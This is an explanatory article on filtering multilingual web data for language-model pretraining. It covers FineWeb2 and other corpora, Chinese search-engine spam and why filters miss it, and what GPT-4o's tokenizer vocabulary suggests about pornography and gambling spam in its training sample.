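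### Repeating the better documents

For each page that survives deduplication, FineWeb2 records how many copies there were. The team uses this number to decide how often a model should see the page, a step they call rehydration. An earlier corpus, TxT360, repeated pages more often the more copies they had, up to ten times. Penedo and colleagues found that the most copied pages tend to be worse, so they let the filters set the weights:

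1. Work out the share of all pages that the filters remove.
2. Work out the same share separately for pages with one copy, two copies and so on.
3. Give a weight of 10 to the copy count with the lowest removal rate, and a weight of 1 to every count whose rate is above the overall one.
4. Interpolate for the counts in between.

Suppose the filters remove 40% of all pages, and the lowest removal rate for any copy count is 20%. With linear interpolation, pages whose copy count has a 30% removal rate get a weight of 5.5. In French and most other languages the team checked, removal rates were high for unique pages and for the most copied ones, and lower for pages in between.

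This method takes little compute, but it uses the rules both to remove pages and to weight the ones that remain. If the rules wrongly reject a kind of page that typically has three copies, the remaining pages with three copies will also get less weight.

The appendix gives average benchmark scores after each step for six languages, from models trained on 350 billion tokens:

| Language | Language identification | Plus deduplication | Plus rules | Plus repetition |
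|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

The rules raised the French score by 22% and the scores of the other five languages by 7% to 11%. This may be because rules designed for English suit French best, but six languages are too few to be sure. In Chinese and Thai, repetition raised the score more than the rules did. Although the average scores rose, the rules lowered reading comprehension scores in Thai (from 17.0 to 16.2) and Turkish (from 17.8 to 15.5). Repetition then raised both above their original levels.

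### How FineWeb2 compares with other corpora

Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb2 with earlier multilingual corpora in the nine test languages and in five more that they had not used to design the filters. FineWeb2 produced the best model in 11 of the 14 languages.

The five new languages are a fairer test of FineWeb2 than the nine it was designed on. It scored highest in three of the five, compared with eight of the nine. Its lead was clear in Japanese (21.8 against 18.0 for the next best) and smaller in Vietnamese and Italian. It essentially tied with HPLT2, a corpus from a European research consortium, in German (17.0 against 17.1) and scored lower than HPLT2 in Indonesian (20.3 against 22.4).

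Some single-language corpora still did better, often ones that native speakers had tuned. Adapting thresholds automatically is a good option for the hundreds of languages that nobody has time to work on individually, but it doesn't replace tuning by someone who can read the pages.

The benchmarks don't measure cultural fit, bias or diversity, and the experiments have other limits. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a small proportion of FineWeb2's languages, and only in fairly short training runs. They chose tasks on which small models improve early, and results on those tasks may differ later in training. They also trained each model on just one language, so the experiments can't show how the filters affect a model trained on many languages together.

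### Local rules and agreement between corpora

In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) accept Arabic pages on which no line ends in punctuation, because people often leave it out in informal writing online. They make the punctuation rule stricter for Turkish. FineWeb2 takes its punctuation threshold from Wikipedia, where editors punctuate, so it may reject informal Arabic pages just for lacking punctuation.

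MixMinMatch selects documents using other teams' filtering decisions. It merges several existing corpora, finds near-duplicates with MinHash and keeps only documents that appear in at least two of the corpora. For Arabic, this reduced 178 billion deduplicated tokens to 54 billion. The method adds almost no computation, since anyone merging corpora has to look for duplicates anyway.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora merged | Documents in two or more |
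|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

Selecting documents by agreement helped in Arabic, but in Hindi and Turkish nearly all of the gain came from merging the corpora. The evidence for agreement is stronger when documents found only in the best single corpus are excluded. The Turkish score then falls to 0.191 for the merged corpus but stays at 0.203 for documents with two or more votes.

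The votes are not really independent. CulturaX, one of the corpora, was made partly from mC4, the multilingual version of C4, so a document found in both may have passed only one team's original selection. Many of the corpora also share rules first developed for English, and a good page that all of them exclude gets no votes. For example, 94% of the documents in ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic corpus, survived deduplication against the other corpora, which suggests that much of its good text was missing from them.

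### Removing unusual pages

Another approach removes documents that look unusual for their language. *DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes each document with eight numbers: its word count, character repetition, word repetition, shares of special characters, common words and offensive words, language-confidence score, and perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The Isolation Forest algorithm then looks for outliers.

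The algorithm repeatedly splits the documents at random, for example by whether they have more than 700 words, until each document is alone. An unusual document tends to be alone after a few splits. A document's anomaly score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and *c* is the number expected for the sample size. With 256 documents, *c* is about 10.2, so a document that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5 and one that takes 5 scores 0.71. The filter removes documents that score above a cut-off.

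In Chinese, a model scored 0.12 when trained on raw data, 0.18 on data filtered with fixed thresholds, and 0.32 on data filtered for anomalies. In Thai the scores were 0.14, 0.13 and 0.18, so fixed thresholds did slightly worse than no filter. The gains from anomaly filtering are large, but the fixed thresholds came from an older project, BigScience, not from FineWeb2's adapted rules. Shen and colleagues also tested only one model, with about a billion parameters.

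The more basic problem is that a filter that removes unusual pages can keep junk when most of the pages with a given label are junk. The published corpus has 1.37 million documents labelled as Linear A, a Bronze Age script that nobody has deciphered. The filter kept 83% of the documents with that label, almost all of which must be something else. The same could happen in FineWeb2's Gilaki data, where genuine Gilaki pages are a minority and might look like anomalies.

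The filter removed 9% of documents written in Chinese characters. FineWeb2's pipeline had already filtered much of this text, so the figure shows how much two sets of filters can differ rather than the share of raw Chinese documents that are bad.

### Scoring pages instead of removing them

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) combines many of the usual rules into one quality score per document. The corpus has about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. It includes documents with scores from 5 to 10, sorted by score so that users can choose their own cut-off.

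In Spanish, a model trained on the lowest-scoring documents did clearly worse than one trained on a random sample. But a model trained on the highest-scoring documents did not do clearly better than the random-sample model, possibly because the top documents were too similar to one another. Results in French were similar. Rules like these seem better at finding the worst pages than at ranking the rest, which is a reason to set lenient thresholds.

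Oepen and colleagues also compared four corpora by training models of 2.15 billion parameters in seven European languages. MADLAD-400, a smaller corpus that Google released in 2023, came first and HPLT 3.0 second, with FineWeb and HPLT 2.0 roughly tied for third. Penedo and colleagues had not included MADLAD-400 in their comparison, so FineWeb2's 11 wins out of 14 don't establish that it is the best multilingual corpus. Neither result shows which corpus is best for Chinese, which was not among the seven languages.

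Speakers who read samples of HPLT 3.0 judged 2% to 8% of the Chinese documents and 13% to 23% of the Japanese documents to be unnatural. This category covers word lists for search engines, heavy boilerplate and obvious machine translation. Such judgments vary a great deal. Of two people who checked Czech, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%.

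## Search-engine spam in Chinese web data and why filters miss it

Search-engine spam is written to raise a site's ranking, unlike ordinary advertising. Google's spam policies cover techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems, but they allow paid links if the site marks them as paid. A badly written recipe blog isn't spam either, because nobody wrote it to manipulate its ranking. Chinese spam often counts as toxic too, because much of it promotes pornography or gambling.

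### The main forms

Keyword stuffing means filling a page with search terms, such as the names of hundreds of cities. Doorway pages are near-identical pages that each target a slightly different search but all lead visitors to the same place. Spammers fill these pages with machine-generated text or copied articles with synonyms swapped in. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) examined pages that attackers had put on hijacked cloud addresses. About 75% used some form of search manipulation, and most of the doorway pages were about gambling and included gambling content from Wikipedia. A perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia would probably rate that text as high quality.

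Attackers also inject spam into other people's sites. *Scalable Detection of Promotional Website Defacements in Black Hat SEO Campaigns* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports injected promotions on 11% of more than 7,000 commercial Chinese websites monitored for five months. Attackers often hide the text in a page's title or metadata, where it affects the page's search ranking but visitors can easily overlook it. Sucuri's *Chinese Gambling Spam Targets World Cup Keywords* describes hacked sites, mostly Chinese, whose source code contains a gambling title while visitors' browsers still display the original. A crawler that saves the source code without running the page's scripts gets the gambling title.

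Spammers can place adverts on a site without hacking it if its search page displays whatever the visitor typed. A spammer creates a link to that page with an advert as the search term, spreads the link around the web and waits for search engines to index the result. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports 11.9 million adverts of this kind on 60,638 domains, including 1,144 belonging to government agencies and 854 to educational institutions. About 88% were in Chinese, though that share may have been raised by the use of Chinese nicknames for messaging apps among the search terms used to find them. *Into the Dark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found abuse of internal search pages on more than 10,000 popular websites.

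### How much of it there is

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global Data Constraints* that most high-quality Chinese text is in apps and private databases that block crawlers, which leaves developers with open sites full of gambling links, pornography and promotion. This is a common and plausible explanation for the state of Chinese web data, but they don't measure how much text the apps hold. The law is another likely cause. Wu and colleagues suggest that operators use search spam partly because their services are illegal in many places, which makes channels such as Google Ads a poor option.

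*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of the amount of spam. The researchers took 1% of the Chinese text from one Common Crawl release per year from 2021 to 2026. They trained a tokenizer on each sample, then had a language model use web search results to sort the tokens into normal text and five kinds of spam. Spam made up 35% of tokens with three or more Chinese characters in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026.

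The 80% figure doesn't measure how much Chinese web text is spam, because ordinary Chinese words are short and produce few long tokens, while a phrase that spammers repeat often enough becomes a single long one. *ChineseWebText* (2023), the paper on a large Chinese corpus, allows a rough check. Its rules removed 37% of the text extracted from an early 2023 crawl, and the finished corpus, which draws on nine crawls, has spam in only 2.35% of its long tokens. If the rules removed nearly all the spam, spam pages can't have made up much more than 37% of the text, although an earlier deduplication step may have removed some too.

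The large swings between years may partly reflect which sites the crawler fetched, since the audit uses only one crawl per year. The audit also can't show whether Chinese has more spam than English, because an English spam phrase usually spans several tokens.

A person in China may see much less spam than a crawler collects. When Wu and colleagues searched for 3,368 Chinese city names, 46% of the Google searches returned at least one of these adverts in the top ten results. Baidu and Sogou, two Chinese search engines, were not heavily affected.

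### One news page and five filters

Spam is hardest to filter when it is mixed with normal text. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found such a page in an October 2019 capture in mC4. They describe it as a news page. Most of its content is normal, but the top and bottom are full of spam, and the phrase 大发快三, the name of an online lottery game, appears 67 times. The folder names in its address are romanized Chinese for "inspirational" and "thoughts after reading". The page may come from a hijacked site or from one that a spammer filled with copied articles.

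Suppose the article has 2,000 characters on 12 lines, and the only spam is this phrase, repeated 67 times in total on one line at the top and one at the bottom. The repetitions add 268 characters, which make up 12% of the page.

An address blocklist would catch the page only if somebody had already listed the site, since nothing in the address suggests gambling. *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese model, describes a blacklist of pornographic, violent and cheating sites. A blacklist can work for sites that carry only such content, but a developer would probably not want to block 1,144 government domains because of their search pages. Scanning the whole address for spam phrases would be better for those pages, because the advert is part of the link.

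Language identification doesn't remove the page because the spam is in Chinese, like the article. The page is in mC4, so it must have met that corpus's 70% confidence threshold.

Repetition rules can miss this spam too, because they usually measure repetition across the whole page. *ChineseWebText* removes a text if repeated 13-character sequences make up more than half of it. The spam here is 12% of the page, so the page passes, and it would still pass if the article were only 300 characters long. Spammers can also put different words between the repetitions, so that few 13-character sequences repeat.

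Perplexity has the same weakness, because it averages over the page. Suppose a small model trained on Wikipedia gives the article a perplexity of 200 and the spam a perplexity of 2,000. If 12% of the tokens are spam, the page's perplexity is 200^0.88 × 2000^0.12, or about 264. A threshold strict enough to reject this page would also reject a clean article that scored 264. A larger neural model might even give the spam a low perplexity, since after a few repetitions the next one is predictable.

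A document-level classifier might keep or reject the page. *ChineseWebText* trained one based on BERT, an early transformer model, to tell curated text from random Common Crawl pages. The curated text included 125,000 news articles, so the article should score well. BERT's input is normally limited to 512 tokens, so it would probably include the top spam line and the start of the article but not the spam at the bottom. *PanGu-α* (2021) used a fastText classifier trained on 10,000 hand-picked junk pages. That classifier learned from actual spam, but fastText averages the words on a page, and most of the words here come from the article.

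*ChineseWebText* tested four such methods on 300 texts and reports how many texts each one accepted and how many of those were good:

| Method | Texts accepted | Good texts among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency regression | 234 | 116 | 50% |
| Perplexity | 245 | 155 | 63% |
| BERT classifier | 103 | 76 | 74% |
| fastText classifier | 76 | 62 | 82% |

The paper presents the fastText classifier as the best of the four because of its precision. But the perplexity filter accepted 155 good texts, so the sample contained at least that many, and the fastText classifier rejected at least 60% of the good texts. The perplexity filter kept most of the good texts but did little filtering, since 63% of the texts it accepted were good, compared with at least 52% of the whole sample.

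### Pairing a good model with a bad one

An ordinary perplexity filter learns only from good text, so it can mistake a well-written casino advert for a good page. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, add a second model trained on bad text. Their good model learned from research papers and textbook-style text, and their bad model from a million tweets and 776,142 spam messages. Each page gets a combined score:

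score = α × (*G* − μ_G)/σ_G − (1 − α) × (*B* − μ_B)/σ_B

*G* and *B* are the page's perplexities under the good and bad models. Subtracting each model's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ puts the two on the same scale. Kim and colleagues set α to 0.7. A low score is good because it means that the page has low perplexity under the good model and high perplexity under the bad one.

Suppose a casino advert and a science article both have a perplexity half a standard deviation below average under the good model, so that perplexity alone can't distinguish them. Under the bad model, the advert is 2 standard deviations below average and the article is 1 above. The advert's combined score is 0.7 × (−0.5) − 0.3 × (−2) = 0.25, and the article's is 0.7 × (−0.5) − 0.3 × 1 = −0.65. A filter that removes pages scoring above 0 would remove only the advert.

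Kim and colleagues tested this on 211 million English documents by keeping the best-scoring 30%. A model trained on Wikipedia kept 55% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had rated as educational, their good model alone kept 71%, and their two models together kept 82%. Adding the second model raised the computing cost only from $1.42 to $2.50.

The idea is good, but this test measures agreement with a classifier of educational value, not how much spam the filter removed. Kim and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the filtered text. The bad model worked slightly better when trained on tweets alone than on spam alone, so the method may be penalising informal writing as much as spam. One text it removed is a chatty anecdote about a girl and her grandfather or father, which isn't spam.

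A Chinese version would need a model trained on Chinese spam. Suppose such a model gives the news article a perplexity of 1,000 and the two spam lines a perplexity of 5. The whole page would then score about 530, lower than a clean article but far higher than a page of pure spam. If the filter scored each line separately, the two spam lines would be obvious.

### Deleting the page or only the spam

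Deleting the whole page to remove 268 characters of spam also discards 2,000 characters of normal text. Keeping the article requires a filter that works line by line and deletes only the two spam lines.

Chinese developers have tried both. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) divided 9,759 sensitive words into two groups. A word from the "black" group removed the whole article, while a word from the "blue" group removed only its paragraph. The same pipeline dropped any paragraph that didn't end in valid punctuation. This rule would remove both spam lines if they were bare lists of phrases, even if no word list included the lottery game, but it would also remove headings and some informal writing. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) deletes a whole text if sensitive characters make up more than half of any line. That test would be good at finding the spam lines, as long as the phrase was on the list, and the developers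 could have used it to delete only those lines.

The best argument for deleting the whole page is that spam on it suggests the rest may not be worth keeping. If a spammer copied the article from a newspaper, the corpus probably has the original, and the copy may use odd synonyms or omit paragraphs. The argument is much weaker for a hijacked university site, which may be the only source of its text.

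Deduplication complicates this choice. Repeating one phrase 67 times adds very few distinct word sequences, so MinHash would treat the spam page and the clean original as near-copies and might keep the spam version. If a later filter deletes that page, the corpus loses the article. Removing spam lines before deduplication prevents this loss.

### Word lists

Most of these Chinese pipelines rely on lists of sensitive words. *ChineseWebText* removes a text if it has more than 0.5 listed words per line. This filter catches the example page only if 大发快三 is on the list, which would give the page 67 listed words on 14 lines, or 4.8 per line.

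Keeping such a list up to date is difficult. *How to Learn Klingon Without a Dictionary* found 478,879 underground keywords on some 2 million pages related to search manipulation, pornography and gambling, almost fifty times as many as *Yuan 1.0* had on its list. The vocabulary changes quickly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared the tokens in consecutive yearly crawls. Of the tokens found in either year, 48% appeared in both for normal text and 15% for gambling text. Spammers also disguise words with characters that look or sound similar, so the website-monitoring system built by Yang, Wang and colleagues restores the original words before searching for them.

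Some spam phrases are made up of harmless words. 菲律宾 means "the Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but 菲律宾申博 is a gambling brand. A blocklist with the separate words would remove pages about studying abroad, so it needs the full phrase.

A short list can still be useful, because some phrases last for years. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found 252 spam tokens in at least 8 of the 11 Chinese corpora they audited, including "watch online" and the name of the Venetian casino. *MindLLM* (2023) supplements a list by counting phrases across a whole website, because frequent repetition on one site is often a bad sign. This could catch the lottery phrase if the spammer had put it on every page of the site.

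### What the cleaned corpora still contain

The audit by Zhang, Tang and colleagues lets readers compare the results of different pipelines. The percentages are again shares of long tokens, so they are much higher than shares of all text would be. An earlier estimate that counted all Chinese tokens in mC4 was only 2% to 3%.

| Corpus (Chinese part) | How its developers made it | Spam share of long tokens |
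|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Common Crawl text, intended as raw data | 83.4% |
| mC4 | Common Crawl with C4-style rules | 25.4% |
| HPLT 3.0 | Web archives with rules and quality scores | 5.0% |
| CulturaX | mC4 and OSCAR, filtered and deduplicated again | 3.4% |
| ChineseWebText, full | Common Crawl with rules and a word list | 2.4% |
| WanJuan | Web pages, books, patents and exams, with safety filters | 0.8% |
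| MAP-CC, web part | Chinese pages from Common Crawl | 0.7% |
| SkyPile | Web pages, filtered with rules and classifiers | 0.6% |
| CCI3-HQ | Trusted Chinese sites and two stages of filtering | 0.6% |
| ChineseWebText, cleaner part | The 40% that its classifier scored highest | 0.5% |
| WuDao | Text-heavy pages with rules | 0.5% |

Filters remove most of the spam. CulturaX combines mC4 and OSCAR, the two corpora with the highest shares of spam in the table, and general-purpose cleaning reduced its share to 3.4%. Much of the spam in raw crawls is probably on pages that contain little else, which are easy to recognise. Pages like the news example are more likely to get through.

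The corpora made specifically for Chinese are the cleanest, but some of them started with cleaner text. WanJuan, for example, includes textbooks and patents, which should have little gambling spam even without filtering. The two versions of ChineseWebText make a fairer comparison because they come from the same pages. The classifier reduced gambling from 0.22% to 0.02% of long tokens but left adult content at 0.05%.

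*ChineseWebText* also reports how much text each step removed, across nine crawls:

| Step | Text left (GB) | Share removed by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 3,113 | n/a |
| Short texts and short lines | 2,991 | 3.9% |
| Traditional characters, or under 30% Chinese | 1,567 | 47.6% |
| Sensitive words | 1,452 | 7.4% |
| Repetition within the text | 1,421 | 2.2% |
| Classifier (cleaner part only) | 600 | 57.8% |

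The developers wanted a corpus in simplified characters, so before running the classifier they deleted texts in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This removed more text than any other step before the classifier, about twelve times as much as the word list, though it had little to do with spam. The loss was avoidable, since *PanGu-α* and *Yuan 1.0* convert traditional characters to simplified ones, and *MindLLM* keeps them as they are.

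### Legitimate text that looks like spam

Spam filters can easily remove lottery news by mistake. China has legal state-run lotteries, and newspapers print their results. But the detector that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built for spam tokens labels "sports lottery" as online gambling. The later audit does the same with "lottery results" and with Double Colour Ball, a game in the state welfare lottery. These labels are only used to measure spam, but a developer who turned them into a word list for filtering would remove ordinary news. For the same reason, the audit probably overstates the amount of spam somewhat.

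Pages about sexual health have the same problem. The 2025 detector labels "sexual disease" as adult content in several models' vocabularies. Under the *ChineseWebText* rule, a 20-line page about infections that used listed words 12 times would average 0.6 listed words per line, and the filter would remove it. *ChineseWebText* describes harmful text as covering sex, gambling, violence, discrimination, drugs and religion, so the filter might also remove a page about a temple festival.

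Tests on real websites give some idea of how often spam detectors are wrong. In *Just Dork and Crawl*, Shalannanda (2025) searched for gambling keywords on Indonesian websites, and about 20% of the results were false alarms. Counting the keywords on each page helped separate these from real spam. The Chinese monitoring system by Yang, Wang and colleagues had a precision of about 89%, so roughly one in nine of its alerts was wrong.

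Product pages are harder to judge because many companies write for both search engines and customers. *ChineseWebText* gives an example of a low-scoring page from a Shanghai company that sells machines for testing how well car paint resists flying gravel. The page keeps repeating the machine's name and lists many car makers, as a keyword-stuffed page would. But it also explains what the machine tests and which industry standards it meets, information a model is unlikely to learn from a newspaper.

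The classifier's threshold also removes a good deal of acceptable text. Three people judged samples from *ChineseWebText* for information, fluency, coherence and toxicity, counting politically sensitive statements as toxic. They accepted 90.6% of the samples from the top 40% of the corpus and 85.3% of those from the top 45%. These figures imply that roughly 40% of the text just below the threshold was good enough to keep.

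## What GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary suggests about spam in its data

OpenAI keeps its training text private, so outsiders can't count the spam in it as they can with mC4 or ChineseWebText. But it does publish its models' vocabularies, which programmers need to count the tokens in a text. Frequent phrases in the tokenizer's sample text get their own tokens, so a vocabulary is a clue to what that text contained. In May 2024, people who looked through GPT-4o's vocabulary found that many of its Chinese tokens were advertising phrases for pornography and gambling sites.

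### How a phrase becomes a token

OpenAI's tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a method from data compression. It starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the text sample, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

Suppose a sample contains only four Chinese phrases: 在线观看 ("watch online") 10 times, 好看 ("good-looking") 5 times, 在线 ("online") 4 times and 观看 ("watch") 3 times. This example starts with whole characters, but a real tokenizer would first have to assemble each one from its three bytes.

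| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 在 + 线 | 14 | 在线 |
| 2 | 观 + 看 | 13 | 观看 |
| 3 | 在线 + 观看 | 10 | 在线观看 |
| 4 | 好 + 看 | 5 | 好看 |

"Watch online", a phrase typical of spam, gets its own token before the ordinary word "good-looking" does. If the tokenizer could make only three merges, "good-looking" would not get its own token.

A whole slogan can become one token in Chinese text written without spaces. Tokenizers usually split text at spaces before they count pairs of adjacent tokens, and they never merge across a split. The English phrase "watch online" would therefore normally stay two tokens, however often it appeared.

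When the tokenizer processes new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. The model then receives a single number for "watch online" instead of its characters, so it has to learn what the number means from the texts where it occurs. This works well for common tokens. OpenAI's guide to its tokenizer, on the Python package site PyPI, gives the example of "ing", which appears so often and in so many contexts that a model learns some grammar from it. It works less well for a casino's slogan, which may appear in the model's training data only on casino pages, or not at all.

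### The discovery in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, roughly twice the size of GPT-4's. One aim was to fit more non-English text into each token, which makes the model cheaper to use. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, extracted the 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest were phrases from pornography or gambling. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a later article from the same magazine that put the number of spam phrases at more than 90.

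Cai concluded that OpenAI had probably not cleaned its Chinese data properly. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. The name of one pornography site appeared in at least five of the tokens, and Google had also indexed that name on a search page of the US National Institutes of Health. This looks like the work of spammers who plant adverts in the search pages of respectable sites.

Other languages seemed less affected. Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, looked at the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and found words like "Pakistan" and "university". Das suspects that most websites in those languages are simple news sites that attract few spammers. One social media user, however, reported a similar problem in Korean.

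### Counting the polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues, who found the spam-laden news page in mC4, followed this discovery with a systematic count. They define a polluted Chinese token as one that encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Six experts with doctorates in subjects including sociology, Chinese linguistics and computer science wrote the definition and divided the tokens into five categories. Six undergraduates then helped them label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens.

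Many of the phrases look innocent. 青青草 means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. When the labellers were unsure, they searched for the phrase on Google, and the instructions told them to check whether at least three of the top five results were pornography or gambling. These are their results for tokens of three or more Chinese characters:

| Category | Example | Tokens | Share of long tokens |
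|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 青青草 ("green grass") | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 免费视频 ("free video") | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous | 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master") | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 传奇私服 ("Legend private server") | 14 | 0.8% |
| All polluted tokens | | 773 | 46.6% |

Some of these labels are debatable, since an honest website may well offer free videos. But gambling and adult content alone make up 41% of the long tokens, so a stricter definition would not change the result much. Zhang and colleagues give a lower figure of 23% in the abstract of the conference version of their paper. It matches the polluted share of all 3,920 tokens in their labelled dataset, which apparently includes two-character tokens. The detailed results are the same in both versions.

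To check other models, the team trained a language model on these labels and had it classify each token with the help of the top ten Google results. The counts of long tokens below are approximate, worked out from the published numbers and percentages:

| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens | Gambling or adult content | Other polluted tokens | Polluted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,660 | 678 | 95 | 46.6% |
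| LLaMA-3 (Meta) | 104 | 2 | 4 | 5.77% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 7,000 | 8 | 110 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 4,800 | 14 | 34 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 (Zhipu) | 7,600 | 6 | 13 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10,000 | 6 | 11 | 0.17% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1,250 | 0 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-4 | Not given | 0 | 0 | 0% |

People labelled GPT-4o's tokens, while software labelled most of the other models' tokens, so the comparison isn't quite even. The software seems to flag too much. Gemma's one "polluted" token means "of the game", and GLM4's include the name of the popular game "League of Legends" and a line from recipes about heating oil in a pan. Correcting such mistakes would widen the gap between GPT-4o and the Chinese models.

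### From a token's rank to its frequency

The number of polluted tokens doesn't show how much of the text was spam, because a phrase gets one token whether it appears ten thousand times or ten million. So Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate frequencies from the order of the tokens. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent pairs first, so a token's ID, its number in the vocabulary, is roughly its frequency rank. In natural language, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). For example, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one.

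The team trained tokenizers on open corpora, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted this formula, where *i* is the token's ID:

*F*(*i*) = e^*a* × *i*^*b*

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data, and *b* is negative because later tokens are rarer. If *b* were −1, token 200,000 would be half as frequent as token 100,000. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, ln *F* = *a* + *b* ln *i*. Tokens scatter widely around any such line, so the team fitted a median line with half of the tokens below it, plus lower and upper lines that enclose nearly all of them.

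The polluted share of the Chinese text is then the estimated size of all polluted tokens divided by that of all Chinese tokens:

share = Σ(polluted) *F* × *S* / Σ(Chinese) *F* × *S*

*S* is the token's length in bytes. Suppose a text contains one polluted token of five characters (15 bytes) and ten occurrences of a normal token of two characters (6 bytes). The polluted share is 15/(15 + 60), or 20%, although only one token in eleven is polluted.

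Zhang and colleagues tested the method on mC4, where they could check the actual polluted share. The formula estimated 3.13%, while verifying each token in the corpus by hand gave 2.14%. The estimate was too high by almost half, but accurate enough to distinguish a corpus with 2% spam from one with 20%. The researchers warn that estimates for single categories are less reliable than the total.

They also tested whether a formula fitted to one corpus works on another, using four open corpora with some Chinese text mixed in. For three of the corpora, at least 96% of the frequencies fell between the lower and upper lines taken from another corpus, but for Dolma only 60% to 69% did. Even the high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lines are far enough apart to enclose nearly every token in the corpus they came from. A token can fall between them and still be much more or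 less common than the median line predicts.

### The estimate for one performer

The best-known number in the paper concerns a Japanese adult-film performer whose Chinese name is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Three fragments of the name are tokens too, and the team judged that all four come only from text about this performer. They estimated the share of pages about the performer in three steps:

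1. From the token's ID, the formula gives the name a share of 0.000085% of the text.
2. Common Crawl pages that contain the name show how much of such a page the name takes up. The paper doesn't print this figure, but its other numbers imply about 0.017%, or one part in 6,000.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.5%.

To check this, they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer on the result. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the three fragments also landed near their GPT-4o positions. Rates clearly above or below 0.5% gave a worse match.

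This check shows that 0.5% could have produced the tokens, but so could other amounts. If the pages in OpenAI's sample repeated the name ten times as often as the Common Crawl pages did, 0.05% would have been enough. Spammers repeat phrases often, and how often varies from site to site.

It is also unclear whether the 0.5% is a share of GPT-4o's training data, as the abstract says, or of its Chinese pretraining data, as the introduction says. The formula divides by Chinese text only, but the check used 0.5% of a mixture that was mostly English. If Chinese made up 5% of OpenAI's sample, for example, 0.5% of the whole sample would be 10% of the Chinese part.

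Zhang and colleagues also report that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", but they seem to have misread their own formula. The two token IDs (185,946 and 188,633) differ by only 1.4%, so the formula gives the tokens almost the same frequency. Nearly all of the reported difference comes from weighting by length, which makes the name count 2.5 times as much because it has five characters and the greeting has two. It is still strange for a performer's name to be as common as a polite greeting, but much less strange than if it were 2.6 times as common.

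Zhang and colleagues call the 0.5% figure speculation that only OpenAI could confirm. There is much stronger evidence that the sample contained a lot of Chinese spam, because byte-pair encoding would not have produced hundreds of gambling and pornography tokens without it.

### What a clean vocabulary shows

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's vocabulary has no polluted tokens because its training text may have been clean. A simpler possibility is that the text contained very little Chinese. Meta built LLaMA-3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to about 100,000 from GPT-4's, and the result has only about 104 long Chinese tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary therefore can't have many more than that, while GPT-4o's has about 1,660.

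GPT-4's smaller vocabulary doesn't fully explain the difference. Given the same sample and settings, byte-pair encoding adds tokens in the same order whatever the final vocabulary size, so a 100,000-token vocabulary would match the first 100,000 tokens of a larger one. "Green grass" is token 56,167 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, so it would also be in GPT-4's if OpenAI had built both from the same text in the same way.

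The older sample must therefore have had less Chinese spam, either because it was cleaner or because it had less Chinese of any kind. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, told MIT Technology Review that the longest Chinese tokens from that sample are terms like "life cycles" and "auto-generation". Both are common in software documentation, so perhaps much of the Chinese text came from programming sites. If so, the vocabulary is not evidence that OpenAI had a better spam filter then.

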